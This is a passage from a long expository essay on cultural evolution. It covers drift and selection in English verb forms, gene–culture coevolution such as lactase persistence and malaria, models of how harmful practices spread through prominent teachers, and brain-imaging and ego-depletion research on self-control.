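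Whether this is selection depends on whether we count people or labels. If we count people, the first experiment shows only cultural attraction, like the other transmission chains in which everyone has one successor. The labels look more like they were competing, since "tuge" came to cover nine pictures while other labels vanished. The second experiment includes selection on labels by design, because the experimenters decided which ones reached the next learner. Finding out whether selection acts on languages that people actually speak requires historical evidence.

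### What random copying can do

Nettle notes that in *The Descent of Man*, Darwin attributed the emergence of certain word forms to selection. But one word can also replace another by chance. Biologists call this drift, and it occurs in any finite population that copies at random.

Suppose that five of ten speakers say "sneaked" and five say "snuck". Ten new speakers each pick one of them at random and copy what they hear. The number who end up saying "snuck" has the same probabilities as the number of heads in ten coin tosses:

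- The split stays at five and five about 25 per cent of the time (252 ÷ 1,024).
- One form or the other reaches at least seven speakers about 34 per cent of the time (352 ÷ 1,024).

The next ten speakers copy from the new proportions, so the split has no tendency to return to half and half. Eventually one form disappears, even though no speaker preferred the other.

Rare forms are especially likely to be lost by chance. If a form has a share p and learners copy M examples, the chance that they miss it is (1 − p)^M. A form with a share of 10 per cent is missed about 35 per cent of the time when learners copy ten examples, but only about once in 38,000 times when they copy 100. The same formula appears in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), a study of language models that learn from text written by earlier models.

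Now suppose that people prefer "snuck" and are one and a half times as likely to copy a speaker who says it. From an even split, each new speaker chooses it with probability 7.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.6. A rise from five of ten speakers to exactly six would happen 25 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent with no preference, so such a rise is almost no evidence of a preference. Among 1,000 speakers, the same preference would move the share to about 60 per cent, while chance alone would seldom move it by more than three points. Anyone who claims that selection changed a language must therefore show that the change was too large, or too consistent in direction, to result from random copying in a population of that effective size.

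### Testing English verbs

When a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, linguists have often taken this S-shaped curve as a sign that something favoured the form. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) showed in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* that simulated random copying, or drift, can produce the same curve once researchers group the data into periods. They then tested real changes against drift using the Frequency Increment Test from genetics.

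Their main source was a collection of more than 100,000 American texts from 1810 to 2009. They found 36 verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, divided the texts into periods, and calculated the regular form's share, v, in each. The test rescales every change between one period and the next:

Y = (v₂ − v₁) ÷ √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the dates of the two periods. The rescaling is needed because drift moves a share further when the forms are evenly matched and when more time passes. A ten-point change from a share of 95 per cent therefore counts more than twice as much as one from 50 per cent. Under drift, the values of Y should average zero. The test rejects drift if their average is so far from zero that drift would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time.

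Six of the 36 verbs passed the test for selection. Four had moved towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). Newberry and colleagues estimated a false-discovery rate of 30 per cent, so about two of the six may be false positives. Drift was enough to explain the record for most of the other verbs, including "spilled" and "burned", which earlier researchers had described as cases of regularisation.

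The moves towards irregular forms are surprising, because a regular past tense is easier to learn. Rhyme may explain some of them. "Dove" spread as "drove" became more common with the arrival of cars, and "quit" replaced "quitted" as people used "hit" and "split" more often. If so, how easy a word is to learn depends partly on the other words people are using at the time.

Newberry and colleagues also tested two changes in English grammar. The first was the spread of "do", as "They say not" became "They don't say". The test rejected drift for this change in negative statements and negative commands, but not in questions. The researchers suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that people then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. In the second change, negation moved from before the verb to after it in two steps, from "Ic ne secge" through "I ne seye not" to "I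 say not". The test rejected drift for both steps.

Selection may have been present even when a test fails to detect it. Newberry and colleagues think that rhyme probably favoured "knit" over "knitted", but too weakly to be distinguished from noise. Noise also seems to be greater for rare verbs, as biologists would expect it to be in small populations. This may help to explain why rare words change faster than common ones.

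### Does the result depend on the grouping?

A writer may not use a given verb for months, so researchers have to pool texts into periods before calculating a share. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis of the 36 verbs with 13 ways of grouping the years. In most groupings, between three and seven verbs passed, which agrees with the original total, but they were not always the same verbs. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" passed in most groupings, and "sneak" failed whenever the periods were equally long.

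The choice of grouping changes the result for "burn". In the original grouping, the first period was long and the regular form already had a share of 86 per cent, which left little change to detect. When Karjus and colleagues grouped the texts by decade, the share rose from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent, a rapid change that looks more like selection than drift. "Spill" has a different problem, because many later uses of "spilt" are adjectives, often in the phrase about crying over spilt milk, and so don't compete with "spilled".

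Karjus and colleagues also simulated changes whose causes they knew. Grouping the data into periods led to more false alarms. The test could also miss strong selection, because the new form took over so fast that most periods showed no change. With a 10 per cent advantage per generation and only ten periods, the test missed selection more than 90 per cent of the time. Their objection undermines confident claims about single words, but not the general finding.

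Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on earlier work in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*. For each verb, they compared how well drift alone and drift with selection explained the record, using a more accurate approximation of random copying. They grouped the texts into periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and looked for results that held for all three period lengths. The clearest cases of selection were "catch", "light", "wake" and "quit", which were becoming more irregular, and "learn", "lean", "burn", "smell", "dwell" and "spill", which were becoming more regular.

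"Burn" and "spill" went from examples of drift to some of the strongest candidates for selection, though the doubt about "spilt" remains. Only "light", "wake" and "smell" had good support for selection in all three studies. For most of the verbs, drift was still hard to rule out.

In a separate test, Guerrero Montero and colleagues examined 19 verbs whose stems end in "d" or "t". The regular form of these verbs follows a simpler rule, but the irregular form is easier to say because it avoids repeating a similar sound. The easier form tended to prevail. This result is more informative than a rejection of drift alone, because ease of pronunciation predicts which forms should spread.

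### Evidence from 2026

Burridge and Vaux (2026), in *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps*, looked for selection in a regional pattern of word use that had stayed stable. They used a survey with about 100,000 responses that asked, among other things, what Americans call the shoes they wear for sport, and they used speakers' years of birth to infer change from 1950 to 2000. The region where people say "sneakers" stayed stable even though about 6 per cent of Americans moved to another county each year, taking their words with them. In simulations where people migrated and copied words without any preference, the region had largely disappeared by 1995. It survived when simulated speakers favoured words that were common around them and had a slight bias between the words.

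The failure of the simulation without preferences is the stronger evidence, because that simulation used migration rates from government data. The simulation with preferences succeeded, but Burridge and Vaux had fitted the strength of the preferences to the same maps. If they are right, "sneakers" lasts mainly because it is useful to talk like one's neighbours, and "tennis shoes" lasts elsewhere for the same reason. A word's survival can be evidence of selection, but only where random copying would have eliminated the word.

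In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026) used 144 new words from the Spanish-language press to fit a model of how people adopt, abandon and revive words. Very different rates produced nearly identical curves. While a word is rare, its growth within a community depends on the difference between adoption and abandonment. A word that gains 30 users for every 100 it has and loses 20 grows as fast as one that gains 15 and loses 5, although people adopt the first more readily and are less likely to abandon the second. Total counts also can't distinguish a few people using a word often from many using it occasionally. Area and colleagues conclude that their data neither establish nor refute spread by contact, and they call for repeated observations of the same speakers.

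### Words and children

These researchers did not count anyone's children and did not need to, because a word spreads when people learn it and use it, whoever their parents are. In the laboratory chains, people passed their languages to strangers. A childless teacher can spread "snuck" to hundreds of pupils, and even a father of eight may not pass on "sneaked" if his children talk like their friends.

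Where children learn language mainly from their parents, large families spread their dialect along with their genes. But people can also favour a linguistic form because it is easy to learn, easy to say or common among their neighbours, and these advantages do not depend on how many children its speakers have.

Speakers give up nothing by saying "snuck", so we can learn little from the word's spread about whether learning can override hunger or fear. Following an ideal of lifelong celibacy is much harder, and people who do so from youth have no children to teach. The ideal can still survive, as words do, if they teach it to enough of other people's children.

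## How do genetic and cultural evolution steer each other?

When a practice leaves its followers with fewer children, people who resist it have more descendants, so genes that make people resist it should become more common and may eventually end it. Genes change slowly, though, and a widespread practice can itself change which genes are an advantage. There are four main views of how this works out in the long run:

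- Genes hold culture on a leash. The biologist Edward O. Wilson and his co-author Charles Lumsden argued that genes limit what people learn, so culture can't stray for long from what serves genetic fitness.
- Memes spread for their own sake, as Blackmore argues, whether or not people's genes benefit.
- Genes and culture coevolve. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, and the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman describe two systems of inheritance, each of which affects how the other evolves.
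- Culture is overtaking genes. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argue that culture adapts so much faster that it is replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance.

### How long is the leash?

Wilson introduced the leash metaphor in *On Human Nature* (1978), writing that "the leash is very long but inevitably values will be constrained" by their effects on the human gene pool. The philosopher Holmes Rolston quotes the passage in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*. Lumsden and Wilson developed the idea in a 1981 book, concluding that culture could not, in the long run, subvert the genetic traits that allow people to learn it.

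The leash argument doesn't require genes to control anyone's choices. Suppose a belief leads people to have fewer children, and some people are less receptive to it because of an inherited temperament. Those people leave more descendants, so the temperament spreads and the belief runs out of converts. The argument is therefore consistent with harmful beliefs flourishing for a lifetime or several centuries, but not on the timescale of genetic change.

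Waring and Wood looked for evidence of genes limiting culture and found little. Their best case is the early Stone Age, when tools stayed the same for nearly two million years, probably because our ancestors lacked the mental capacity to improve on what they had learned. They also note that languages tend to acquire colour words in a similar order, starting with black and white, then red, then yellow or green. Human vision probably explains this order, but it doesn't limit how many colour words a language can have.

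Boyd and Richerson discuss a subtler influence, which the anthropologist Pascal Boyer found in his work on ghost beliefs among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. Once Fang children learn that ghosts are conscious beings, nobody has to tell them that ghosts can see or have desires, because the children infer this from inherited assumptions about minds.

In all these examples, genes affect what people can learn or how they fill in the gaps. None shows genes ending a practice because it reduced fitness, which is what the leash is supposed to do.

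Rolston objects that the brain has far too many connections for genes to specify, and that cultures change too quickly for genes to keep up. Selection should therefore have favoured a general ability to learn, and a baby from any population can grow up to speak any language. This is a good argument against genes for particular beliefs, but a weaker one against inherited appetites. Genes can make people hungry without specifying every connection in the brain, and people who learn very different cuisines all get hungry.

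### How dairy farming changed human genes

In gene–culture coevolution, inherited predispositions influence what people learn, and what people learn changes the selection on their genes (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025, *Not by Selection Alone*). Cavalli-Sforza presented an early version of the coevolutionary approach at a conference in Romania in 1970 (Brinitzer, 2024, *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*). He proposed describing cultural change mathematically, as geneticists already described biological change, so that researchers could model the two together.

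The best-known example is the ability of some adults to digest milk. Most humans, like most other mammals, lose the ability to digest lactose, the main sugar in milk, as they grow up. In some populations with a long history of cattle farming, many adults can still digest it because they carry variants in or near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down.

The usual explanation for why some adults can digest milk starts with culture. People began to keep cattle and drink the milk. Adults who could digest it had more surviving children, so the genetic variants behind this ability spread, and a population that could digest milk then had more reason to keep dairy animals. Kasser and colleagues report that selection on the lactase gene was among the strongest estimated anywhere in the human genome.

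Some details of how dairying drove this selection remain uncertain. One study found that the strength of selection did not match how much milk different populations used. People can remove much of the lactose by fermenting milk into yogurt, and gut bacteria may help some people digest the rest. The genetic variants would have been less useful where people ate yogurt instead of drinking fresh milk. One cultural practice, fermentation, could therefore have weakened the selection that another, dairying, had created.

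A second example shows that coevolution doesn't always make people healthier. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* (Fogarty and Otto, 2024) describes how slash-and-burn farming created standing water and exposed people to more malaria-carrying mosquitoes. This favoured a variant of the haemoglobin gene. One copy gives some protection against malaria, but two copies often deform the red blood cells and cause anaemia. The variant spread because many carriers had only one copy, but when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit two.

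Culture can also make a gene variant more common when the variant has no effect on fitness. Suppose a useful practice begins with someone who carries such a neutral variant, and children tend to learn from the parent whose variant they share. People with the practice have more children, who often also inherit the variant. In simulations, Fogarty and Otto found that the variant could become more common, but the effect was appreciable only when children seldom learned from the parent whose variant they didn't share. A genetic change that accompanies a custom therefore doesn't by itself show that the custom gave the gene an advantage. Kasser and colleagues add that chance and migration explain much of human genetic variation, and that culture affects these too, for instance by influencing where people travel and trade.

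Farmers who drank milk or cleared a forest were presumably trying to feed themselves, so they didn't need to resist an evolved drive. The milk and malaria cases therefore show that learned behaviour can change human genes, but not that learned goals can override evolved drives.

### Why useful learning also spreads harmful practices

Boyd and Richerson ask readers to imagine being left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins and having to build a kayak. Most would fail, even if they knew what a kayak looked like. Yet for at least 80 generations, Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could travel at up to 7 knots. The knowledge needed to build one isn't innate, and nobody could work it all out alone. A young hunter can try one or two changes to the design but otherwise has to trust what others do.

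Boyd and Richerson argue that this trust has an unavoidable drawback, because people who accept useful advice they can't check will also accept some harmful advice. They compare the problem to taste. A dislike of bitterness protects people from many poisons, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter foods are safe once cooked. A more accurate sense of taste would need more complex sensory organs, and selection has produced one that works well enough without them. Similarly, people have no inherited way to accept every useful practice and reject every harmful one.

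They do have transmission biases, which are tendencies to learn from certain people or to prefer certain content. These biases are useful on average, but each can also spread harm:

- Learners who copy successful people often can't tell which habits led to the success. An apprentice may copy the best hunter's harpoon along with a dangerous ritual he performs before every hunt.
- Learners who copy the majority avoid many mistakes that they would make on their own, but they also keep a harmful custom going once most people follow it.
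- People who pay attention to frightening stories hear more warnings about real dangers, as well as more false rumours.

Through experience, people correct some errors faster than others. A hunter soon finds out if his kayak leaks, but the effects of a marriage custom may take decades to appear, and nobody can see how the same family would have fared under another. Boyd and Richerson mention witchcraft, the causes of malaria and the choice of a spouse as matters where people find it hard to judge what works. Harmful practices should therefore survive more easily in these areas than in boatbuilding.

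### A model of parents and prominent adults

Boyd and Richerson point out that people learn much of their culture from adults other than their parents, which allows harmful practices to spread. A simplified model based on their work shows when such practices spread.

Suppose a small share p of adults follow some practice. Each child learns from a parent with probability v, and otherwise from a prominent adult, such as a teacher or priest. The practice reduces its followers' number of children by a fraction s, but makes each follower (1 + t) times as likely as a non-follower to be the prominent adult. For simplicity, assume that only one parent matters for each child and that children copy exactly whoever they learn from.

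While the practice is rare, about p(1 − s) of the children have a parent who follows it, and about p(1 + t) of the prominent adults follow it. Its share in the next generation, p′, is therefore:

p′ = v × p(1 − s) + (1 − v) × p(1 + t)

p′ = p[1 + (1 − v)t − vs]

The practice spreads if the number in square brackets is greater than 1, which requires:

(1 − v)t > vs

The left side is what the practice gains from prominent adults, and the right side is what it loses because its followers have fewer children to teach. If children learn from parents half of the time and the practice halves the number of children, v and s are both 0.5 and t must exceed 0.5, meaning followers must be more than one and a half times as likely as non-followers to become prominent. If they are twice as likely (t = 1), the practice grows by 25 per cent a generation, for example from 1 per cent of adults to 1.25 per cent.

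If children learn only from their parents, v = 1 and the left side is zero, so a harmful practice never spreads. If they learn from their parents 90% of the time, a practice that halves the number of children spreads only if t is greater than 4.5. But a practice that leaves its followers with no children can spread if children learn from their parents only half the time and followers are more than twice as likely to become prominent. The Shakers, a celibate sect that Boyd and Richerson cite as a failure, did not recruit enough followers.

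Once the practice is common, the approximations no longer hold, because followers increasingly compete with one another for prominence. With the exact shares, the equation becomes:

p′ = v × p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps) + (1 − v) × p(1 + t) ÷ (1 + pt)

Setting p′ equal to p gives the share at which a spreading practice stops growing:

p = (1 − v)/s − v/t

If this comes to 1 or more, the practice spreads to the whole population. With v and s at 0.5 and t at 1, it stops spreading at half the population. At that point, a third of children have a parent who follows the practice, and two thirds of prominent adults follow it. Children learn equally often from parents and prominent adults, so half of them adopt it. The population has a quarter fewer children than it would without the practice, so it may shrink or lose ground to its neighbours. The model leaves this out because it tracks only the practice's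 share.

The model also assumes that learning runs in one direction. This suits a child who learns a religious rule from a priest better than the two researchers in Nettle's example, who keep changing each other's minds. The model treats s and t as independent too, although prominent people may have more children because of their position. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, discusses this possibility. If people copy those with prestige, and prestige leads to more surviving children, cultural and genetic evolution will tend to have similar results. Selection may even have shaped the habit of copying prestigious people for this reason.

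Blackmore's view therefore fits some conditions better than others. A practice that reduces genetic fitness can still spread widely if it makes people prominent and they teach other people's children. It is much less likely to do so where parents do most of the teaching, or where prominent people also have the largest families.

### Two kinds of cultural selection

The two sides of the inequality correspond to two kinds of selection that researchers too often fail to distinguish, according to *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission* (Micheletti, 2020). A practice may become common because its followers have more children (cultural selection on biological fitness) or because they attract more learners (cultural selection on cultural fitness). In the model, the first kind of selection works against the practice, while the second favours it.

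Micheletti illustrates the difference with two groups, orange and blue. In the first case, orange adults have more children and pass their practice on to them. The young then copy one another at random, and a limited number reach adulthood. The orange practice still spreads because there were more orange children to begin with. Selection on biological fitness can therefore spread a practice even if people don't learn only from their parents. In the second case, both groups have the same number of children, who are born without either practice, but orange adults attract more learners.

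When people copy others without bias, selection on biological fitness favours the same kinds of behaviour in culture as in genes. The strength of the effect may differ, though, because it depends on cultural relatedness, the probability that two people share a practice. Two pupils of the same teacher may be closely related culturally even if they have no recent common ancestor. A custom of helping fellow pupils might therefore spread where a gene for helping them would not. Selection on cultural fitness, by contrast, can favour practices that leave people with fewer descendants.

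We can't tell from a practice's spread alone whether it helped people pass on their genes. Dairy farming might have spread because dairy farmers had more surviving children, because their neighbours copied them, or both. To find out, researchers would need to know how many surviving children the farmers had and how many people learned dairying from the farmers.

### When would genes for resistance spread?

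The model of parents and prominent adults leaves genes out. To see when they might act as a leash, suppose that a gene makes its carriers refuse a harmful practice. Anyone without the gene has a probability a of adopting the practice, and therefore loses a fraction as of their expected children on average. Carriers avoid this loss, but resistance itself costs them a fraction c. The gene spreads if:

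as > c

In the earlier example, half of the population adopted a practice that halved the number of their children, so the average number of children fell by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or a quarter. If resistance had no drawbacks, carriers of a gene for it would have a third more children than everyone else (1 ÷ 0.75). If the gene passed directly from parent to child and this advantage stayed constant, the gene would take about 16 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. That is roughly 400 years, which is fast for genetic evolution but longer than many customs last. In reality it would take longer, because the practice would become rarer as carriers became more common, which would shrink their advantage.

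Resistance would probably also have drawbacks. A gene that made people distrust their teachers in general would protect them from harmful rituals, but might also stop them from learning to build a kayak. If distrust reduced their expected number of children by 30 per cent, the gene would not spread, because the benefit of 0.25 is smaller than the loss of 0.30. Boyd and Richerson conclude that selection balances the benefits of imitation against the risk of adopting dangerous beliefs, so some credulity will remain.

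Other people can also penalise resistance. Vromen explains that in a society with strong norms, people may refuse to share food with rule-breakers or to marry them. Selection then favours genes that help people absorb the local norms. This is close to the opposite of genes holding culture on a leash, because culture makes people more willing to accept its practices, including those that reduce their fitness.

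Genes for resistance are therefore most likely to spread when a practice does great harm, affects many people and lasts for many generations, and when people can resist it without rejecting useful teaching. A stronger version of an existing drive might sometimes help people resist a harmful practice in this way. Stronger sexual desire, for instance, could make it harder to keep a vow of celibacy without making it harder to learn a craft. It is unclear whether this has ever happened, since it would require a celibate ideal that threatened a large part of the population for centuries.

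### Is culture overtaking genes?

Waring and Wood argue that culture increasingly outweighs genes in human evolution, because people now solve many problems by cultural means before genetic evolution has time to respond. They call this cultural pre-emption. One of their main examples is the Caesarean section, which lets mothers and babies survive births that would once have killed them, and so weakens selection against traits that make birth dangerous. Because hospitals and medical training depend on large groups, Waring and Wood also expect the group to replace the individual as the main unit of human evolution. They compare this with earlier transitions in which single cells evolved into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies.

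They published a fuller version in *BioScience* in 2025. In a preprint with nearly the same title, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, use an equation from animal breeding to explain why culture changes faster:

ΔZ = h²S ÷ G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait over time, S is how far the chosen parents or teachers differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference which the next generation inherits, and G is the length of a generation. If the chosen individuals are 2 points above average and the next generation inherits half of the difference, the trait rises by 1 point a generation. That is 0.04 points a year with a genetic generation of 25 years, and 1 point a year, 25 times as fast, with a cultural generation of one year.

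The equation gives the speed of a change but not its benefit, and a harmful practice can spread quickly if it makes people prominent. Waring and Wood cite early farming as an example of groups succeeding at the expense of individuals, because farming societies spread across most of the world even though the first farmers were often less healthy and less well nourished than people before them. But poor health doesn't show that farmers had fewer surviving children. Without Micheletti's distinction, we can't tell whether farming spread because of its effect on genetic fitness or despite it.

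The biologist Stephen Stearns had earlier argued that humans might be stuck partway through such a transition because migration mixes the genes of different groups. Eörs Szathmáry likewise thought that human groups were too short-lived. Waring and Wood answer the point about migration well by replying that cultural groups can remain distinct and compete even when their members' genes mix. Their reply is less convincing against the psychologist Selin Kesebir's point that people belong to several groups at once. Unlike a cell, which belongs to one body, a person may belong to a nation, a church and a company with conflicting aims. Waring and Wood say that membership doesn't have to be exclusive or permanent, but this makes it harder to say which group has become the new individual. People also still have children of their own, unlike most of the cells in a body.

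Their proposed measure of the transition can also fall when people come to depend more on culture. It divides the differences between people that culture explains by the differences that culture and genes explain together. Suppose that unequal access to food accounts for 40 per cent of the differences in height in a country, and genes for another 40 per cent. The measure is then 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. If the government feeds every child well, and the variation due to food shrinks to a quarter of its former size while the variation due to genes stays the same, the measure falls to 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. The lower value would mean that culture had become less important, although children now depend more than ever on a cultural institution.

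Waring and Wood's examples of pre-emption include nutrient supplements for people with unbalanced modern diets, sleeping masks for people disturbed by artificial light, and gluten-free food. In these cases people use culture to deal with problems that culture helped to create, so it isn't clear that culture has taken over work that genes used to do. Caesarean sections do weaken one kind of selection. But the history of malaria shows that a cultural change can also create strong selection on genes, and Waring and Wood accept that selection still favours fertility in some populations.

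Waring and Wood are more cautious about the present than their slogans suggest. They acknowledge in the preprint that genes still have an overwhelmingly large role in human traits, and that the transition is far from complete. They did not measure their two indices over time, although they propose to collect such data. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, an announcement of the 2025 paper, Waring asks whether a person's genes or country matters more for how their life turns out. Country may well matter more for many people's health and prosperity, but that doesn't tell us which system of inheritance is changing human behaviour, or in what direction.

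There is good evidence that culture can change the selection on genes, and good theoretical reason to think that people can adopt practices that reduce their genetic fitness. The claim that culture is replacing genes is much less certain. Even if it is true, people may be using culture mainly to satisfy their evolved drives. Eyeglasses, caesarean sections and fertility treatment, for example, help people see, survive and have children without requiring anyone to go hungry or face death for an ideal.

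## How do people act against hunger, pain and fear of death?

A prisoner on hunger strike might refuse food within his reach in at least three ways. He may want the food as much as ever but restrain the drive to eat. He may come to value the food differently, so that it hardly tempts him because eating it would mean surrender. Or he may counter his hunger with another drive, such as loyalty to his comrades or dread of their contempt.

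Of the three, restraint most clearly passes the four tests for an override. Revaluation weakens the drive, so there is less to override, and a rival drive may fail the fourth test, which rules out other evolved motives. The same person may use all three in one afternoon, and an observer would see only that the person isn't eating. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in brain activity, in what people say they like, and in what they refuse to trade.

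### Dieters in a brain scanner

The best-known brain study of restraint, *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009), scanned people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated 50 snack foods separately for taste and health. The experimenters then picked a food that each dieter had rated neutral on both, and asked the dieter to choose between it and each of the others. At the end they carried out one of the choices, so a dieter who chose chocolate might end up eating it.

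Hare and colleagues used these choices to compare 19 self-controllers with 18 people who showed little self-control. The self-controllers turned down most of the foods they found tasty but unhealthy, while the others chose by taste alone.

Two parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, mattered most. Activity in the ventromedial part (vmPFC), low and near the midline, rose with how much a person wanted a food, whether or not the person was exercising self-control. It followed both taste and health ratings in the self-controllers, but only taste ratings in the others. A region on the left that Hare and colleagues identified as dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), higher up and further to the side, was more active when people resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. The researchers concluded that the dlPFC helps to include long-term concerns such as health in the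 value that the vmPFC computes. They found no direct connection between the two regions, but found an indirect one through a third region.

A simple sum shows how this could work:

value = (taste weight × taste) + (health weight × health)

Suppose a cream cake scores +2 for taste and −2 for health. Someone who gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0 values the cake at +2 and eats it. Someone who gives taste the same weight but health a weight of 1.5 values it at 2 − 3 = −1 and turns it down. The cake tastes just as good to both of them. By the time the second person chooses, she prefers not to eat the cake, so she doesn't have to hold back an impulse.

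Psychologists disagree about whether self-control usually works this way or requires people to suppress an impulse. *Real-Life Self-Control is Predicted by Parietal Activity During Preference Decision Making*, a later brain-imaging study, describes inhibition as only one route to self-control and mentions thinking ahead about consequences as another. Hare's account combines the two views because it has a single value signal but needs a control region to add health considerations to that signal.

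### A second helping

In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands, after registering their plans in advance. Only six people met the original definition of a self-controller, so the researchers relaxed it and compared 15 self-controllers with the other 65.

In the replication, vmPFC activity again rose with how much people wanted a food, and in the self-controllers it again reflected how healthy the food was. But the difference between the self-controllers and the other group was not statistically significant, and the original study had not tested it directly.

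The finding about the control region replicated much less well. The self-controllers showed no extra dlPFC activity when they resisted. Scholz and colleagues could recover the original pattern by taking, for each person, the single most responsive point in the region. But the same procedure also produced the pattern in white matter, the brain's wiring, where the signal should not differ between resisting and giving in, so the procedure could evidently produce the result by itself.

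With only 15 self-controllers, the replication could have missed a modest effect. Still, Scholz and colleagues suggest a plausible alternative, that people who are good at refusing cake may find it less tempting and so need little restraint to refuse it.

There is also some evidence that self-control may change what people eat only while they keep exerting it. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* links dlPFC activity to changes in food choice that faded once people stopped trying to regulate themselves.

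### What brain imaging cannot show

These studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It can show that a region was more active while someone refused a food, but not that the activity caused the refusal. The same region may also be active during memory, attention and many other tasks, so a researcher can't infer restraint from its activity alone.

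A scan also can't show where a goal came from, since a learned wish to be healthy and an inherited disgust might both lower the value signal for a greasy burger. And these dieters weren't going hungry. Someone who refused the chocolate was choosing the neutral food instead, which is very different from choosing to eat nothing.

Researchers can test whether a brain region affects behavior by disrupting it. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (2010), Figner, Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex while people chose between sums of money. After disruption on the left side, but not the right, people more often chose a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one. Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain* reports no real difference between the groups when both rewards lay in the future, as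 in a choice between $20 in two weeks and $30 in four.

People's judgements of how much the rewards were worth didn't change either. This suggests that the pulses weakened people's ability to act on a valuation without changing the valuation itself. That looks like restraint in the ordinary sense, and it fits poorly with the idea that control works by changing the value signal. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC are associated with temporal discounting*, by contrast, links patience over money to the same two regions as in Hare's dieters.

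Money is not a drive, though, and Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging*, find that comparable imaging and lesion studies of delayed rewards often appear to contradict one another. Studies of pain also seem to conflict. *Stimulating Self-Regulation*, a review of experiments with weak electric currents, includes one in which a current meant to excite the left dlPFC reduced pain, and another in which a current of the opposite polarity, usually meant to dampen activity, increased people's tolerance of pain. Prefrontal regions probably contribute to restraint, but no one has found where in the brain learned goals override drives.

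### Does willpower run out?

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that restraint draws on a supply that runs down, an effect they called ego depletion. If they are right, any goal that depends on restraint should eventually fail. In their most famous experiment, students who had skipped a meal sat beside freshly baked chocolate biscuits but had to eat radishes. They then gave up on an insoluble puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for students who had eaten the chocolate.

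Hundreds of experiments followed, most of which gave people two tasks in a row. A 2010 review pooled them and estimated the effect at d = 0.62, meaning that the group averages differed by 0.62 times the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 67 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

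However, journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* describes reanalyses suggesting that this bias may have affected the depletion literature, and found no depletion in data from Many Labs 3, a large collaborative project. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, ran one procedure in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect of d = 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. Critics objected that the tasks were unusual for this field.

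Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, therefore asked depletion researchers to nominate good tasks. They tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In some laboratories, people crossed out the letter "e" in a text, half of them under a complicated rule, and then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible. In others, people wrote a story about a trip, half of them without using the letters A and N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. The depletion effect was d = 0.06 and not significant in the analysis that excluded about 30 per cent of participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, it was significant but still tiny, at d = 0.08.

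Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this test does not settle whether ego depletion exists. People who wrote without the letters A and N found it far harder than ordinary writing, and the difference was much bigger than in the other version. They still showed almost no depletion (d = 0.01), which suggests that the first task was not simply too easy and that finding a task hard is not enough to cause depletion.

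Duration may matter more, since the writing lasted only five minutes. *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, by Dang, Barker and colleagues, found a small effect of 0.10 across twelve laboratories. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later had people spend 30 to 40 minutes looking away from things that suddenly appeared on a screen. The participants then had to press a button for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35. At that size, a tired person does worse than a less tired one about 59 times in 100.

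In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), Baumeister and his co-authors claim that the replicability of depletion "has now been well established". The 2025 result supports their view that long, demanding mental work can make people worse at restraining themselves. But it doesn't show that a resource has run low. People might equally be bored or unwilling to continue an unpleasant task. The theory itself now explains depletion more by people conserving energy than by their running out of it.

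No participant in these replications had to resist hunger for long. Hunger strikers can't take a break from hunger the way a tired student can take a break from a task. If refusing food took the kind of effort that fades within an hour, long hunger strikes would be very hard to explain. People who sustain them probably depend on something besides repeated effort, such as a rule they no longer reconsider, a changed view of what eating would mean, or other people.

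### Learning to like a burn

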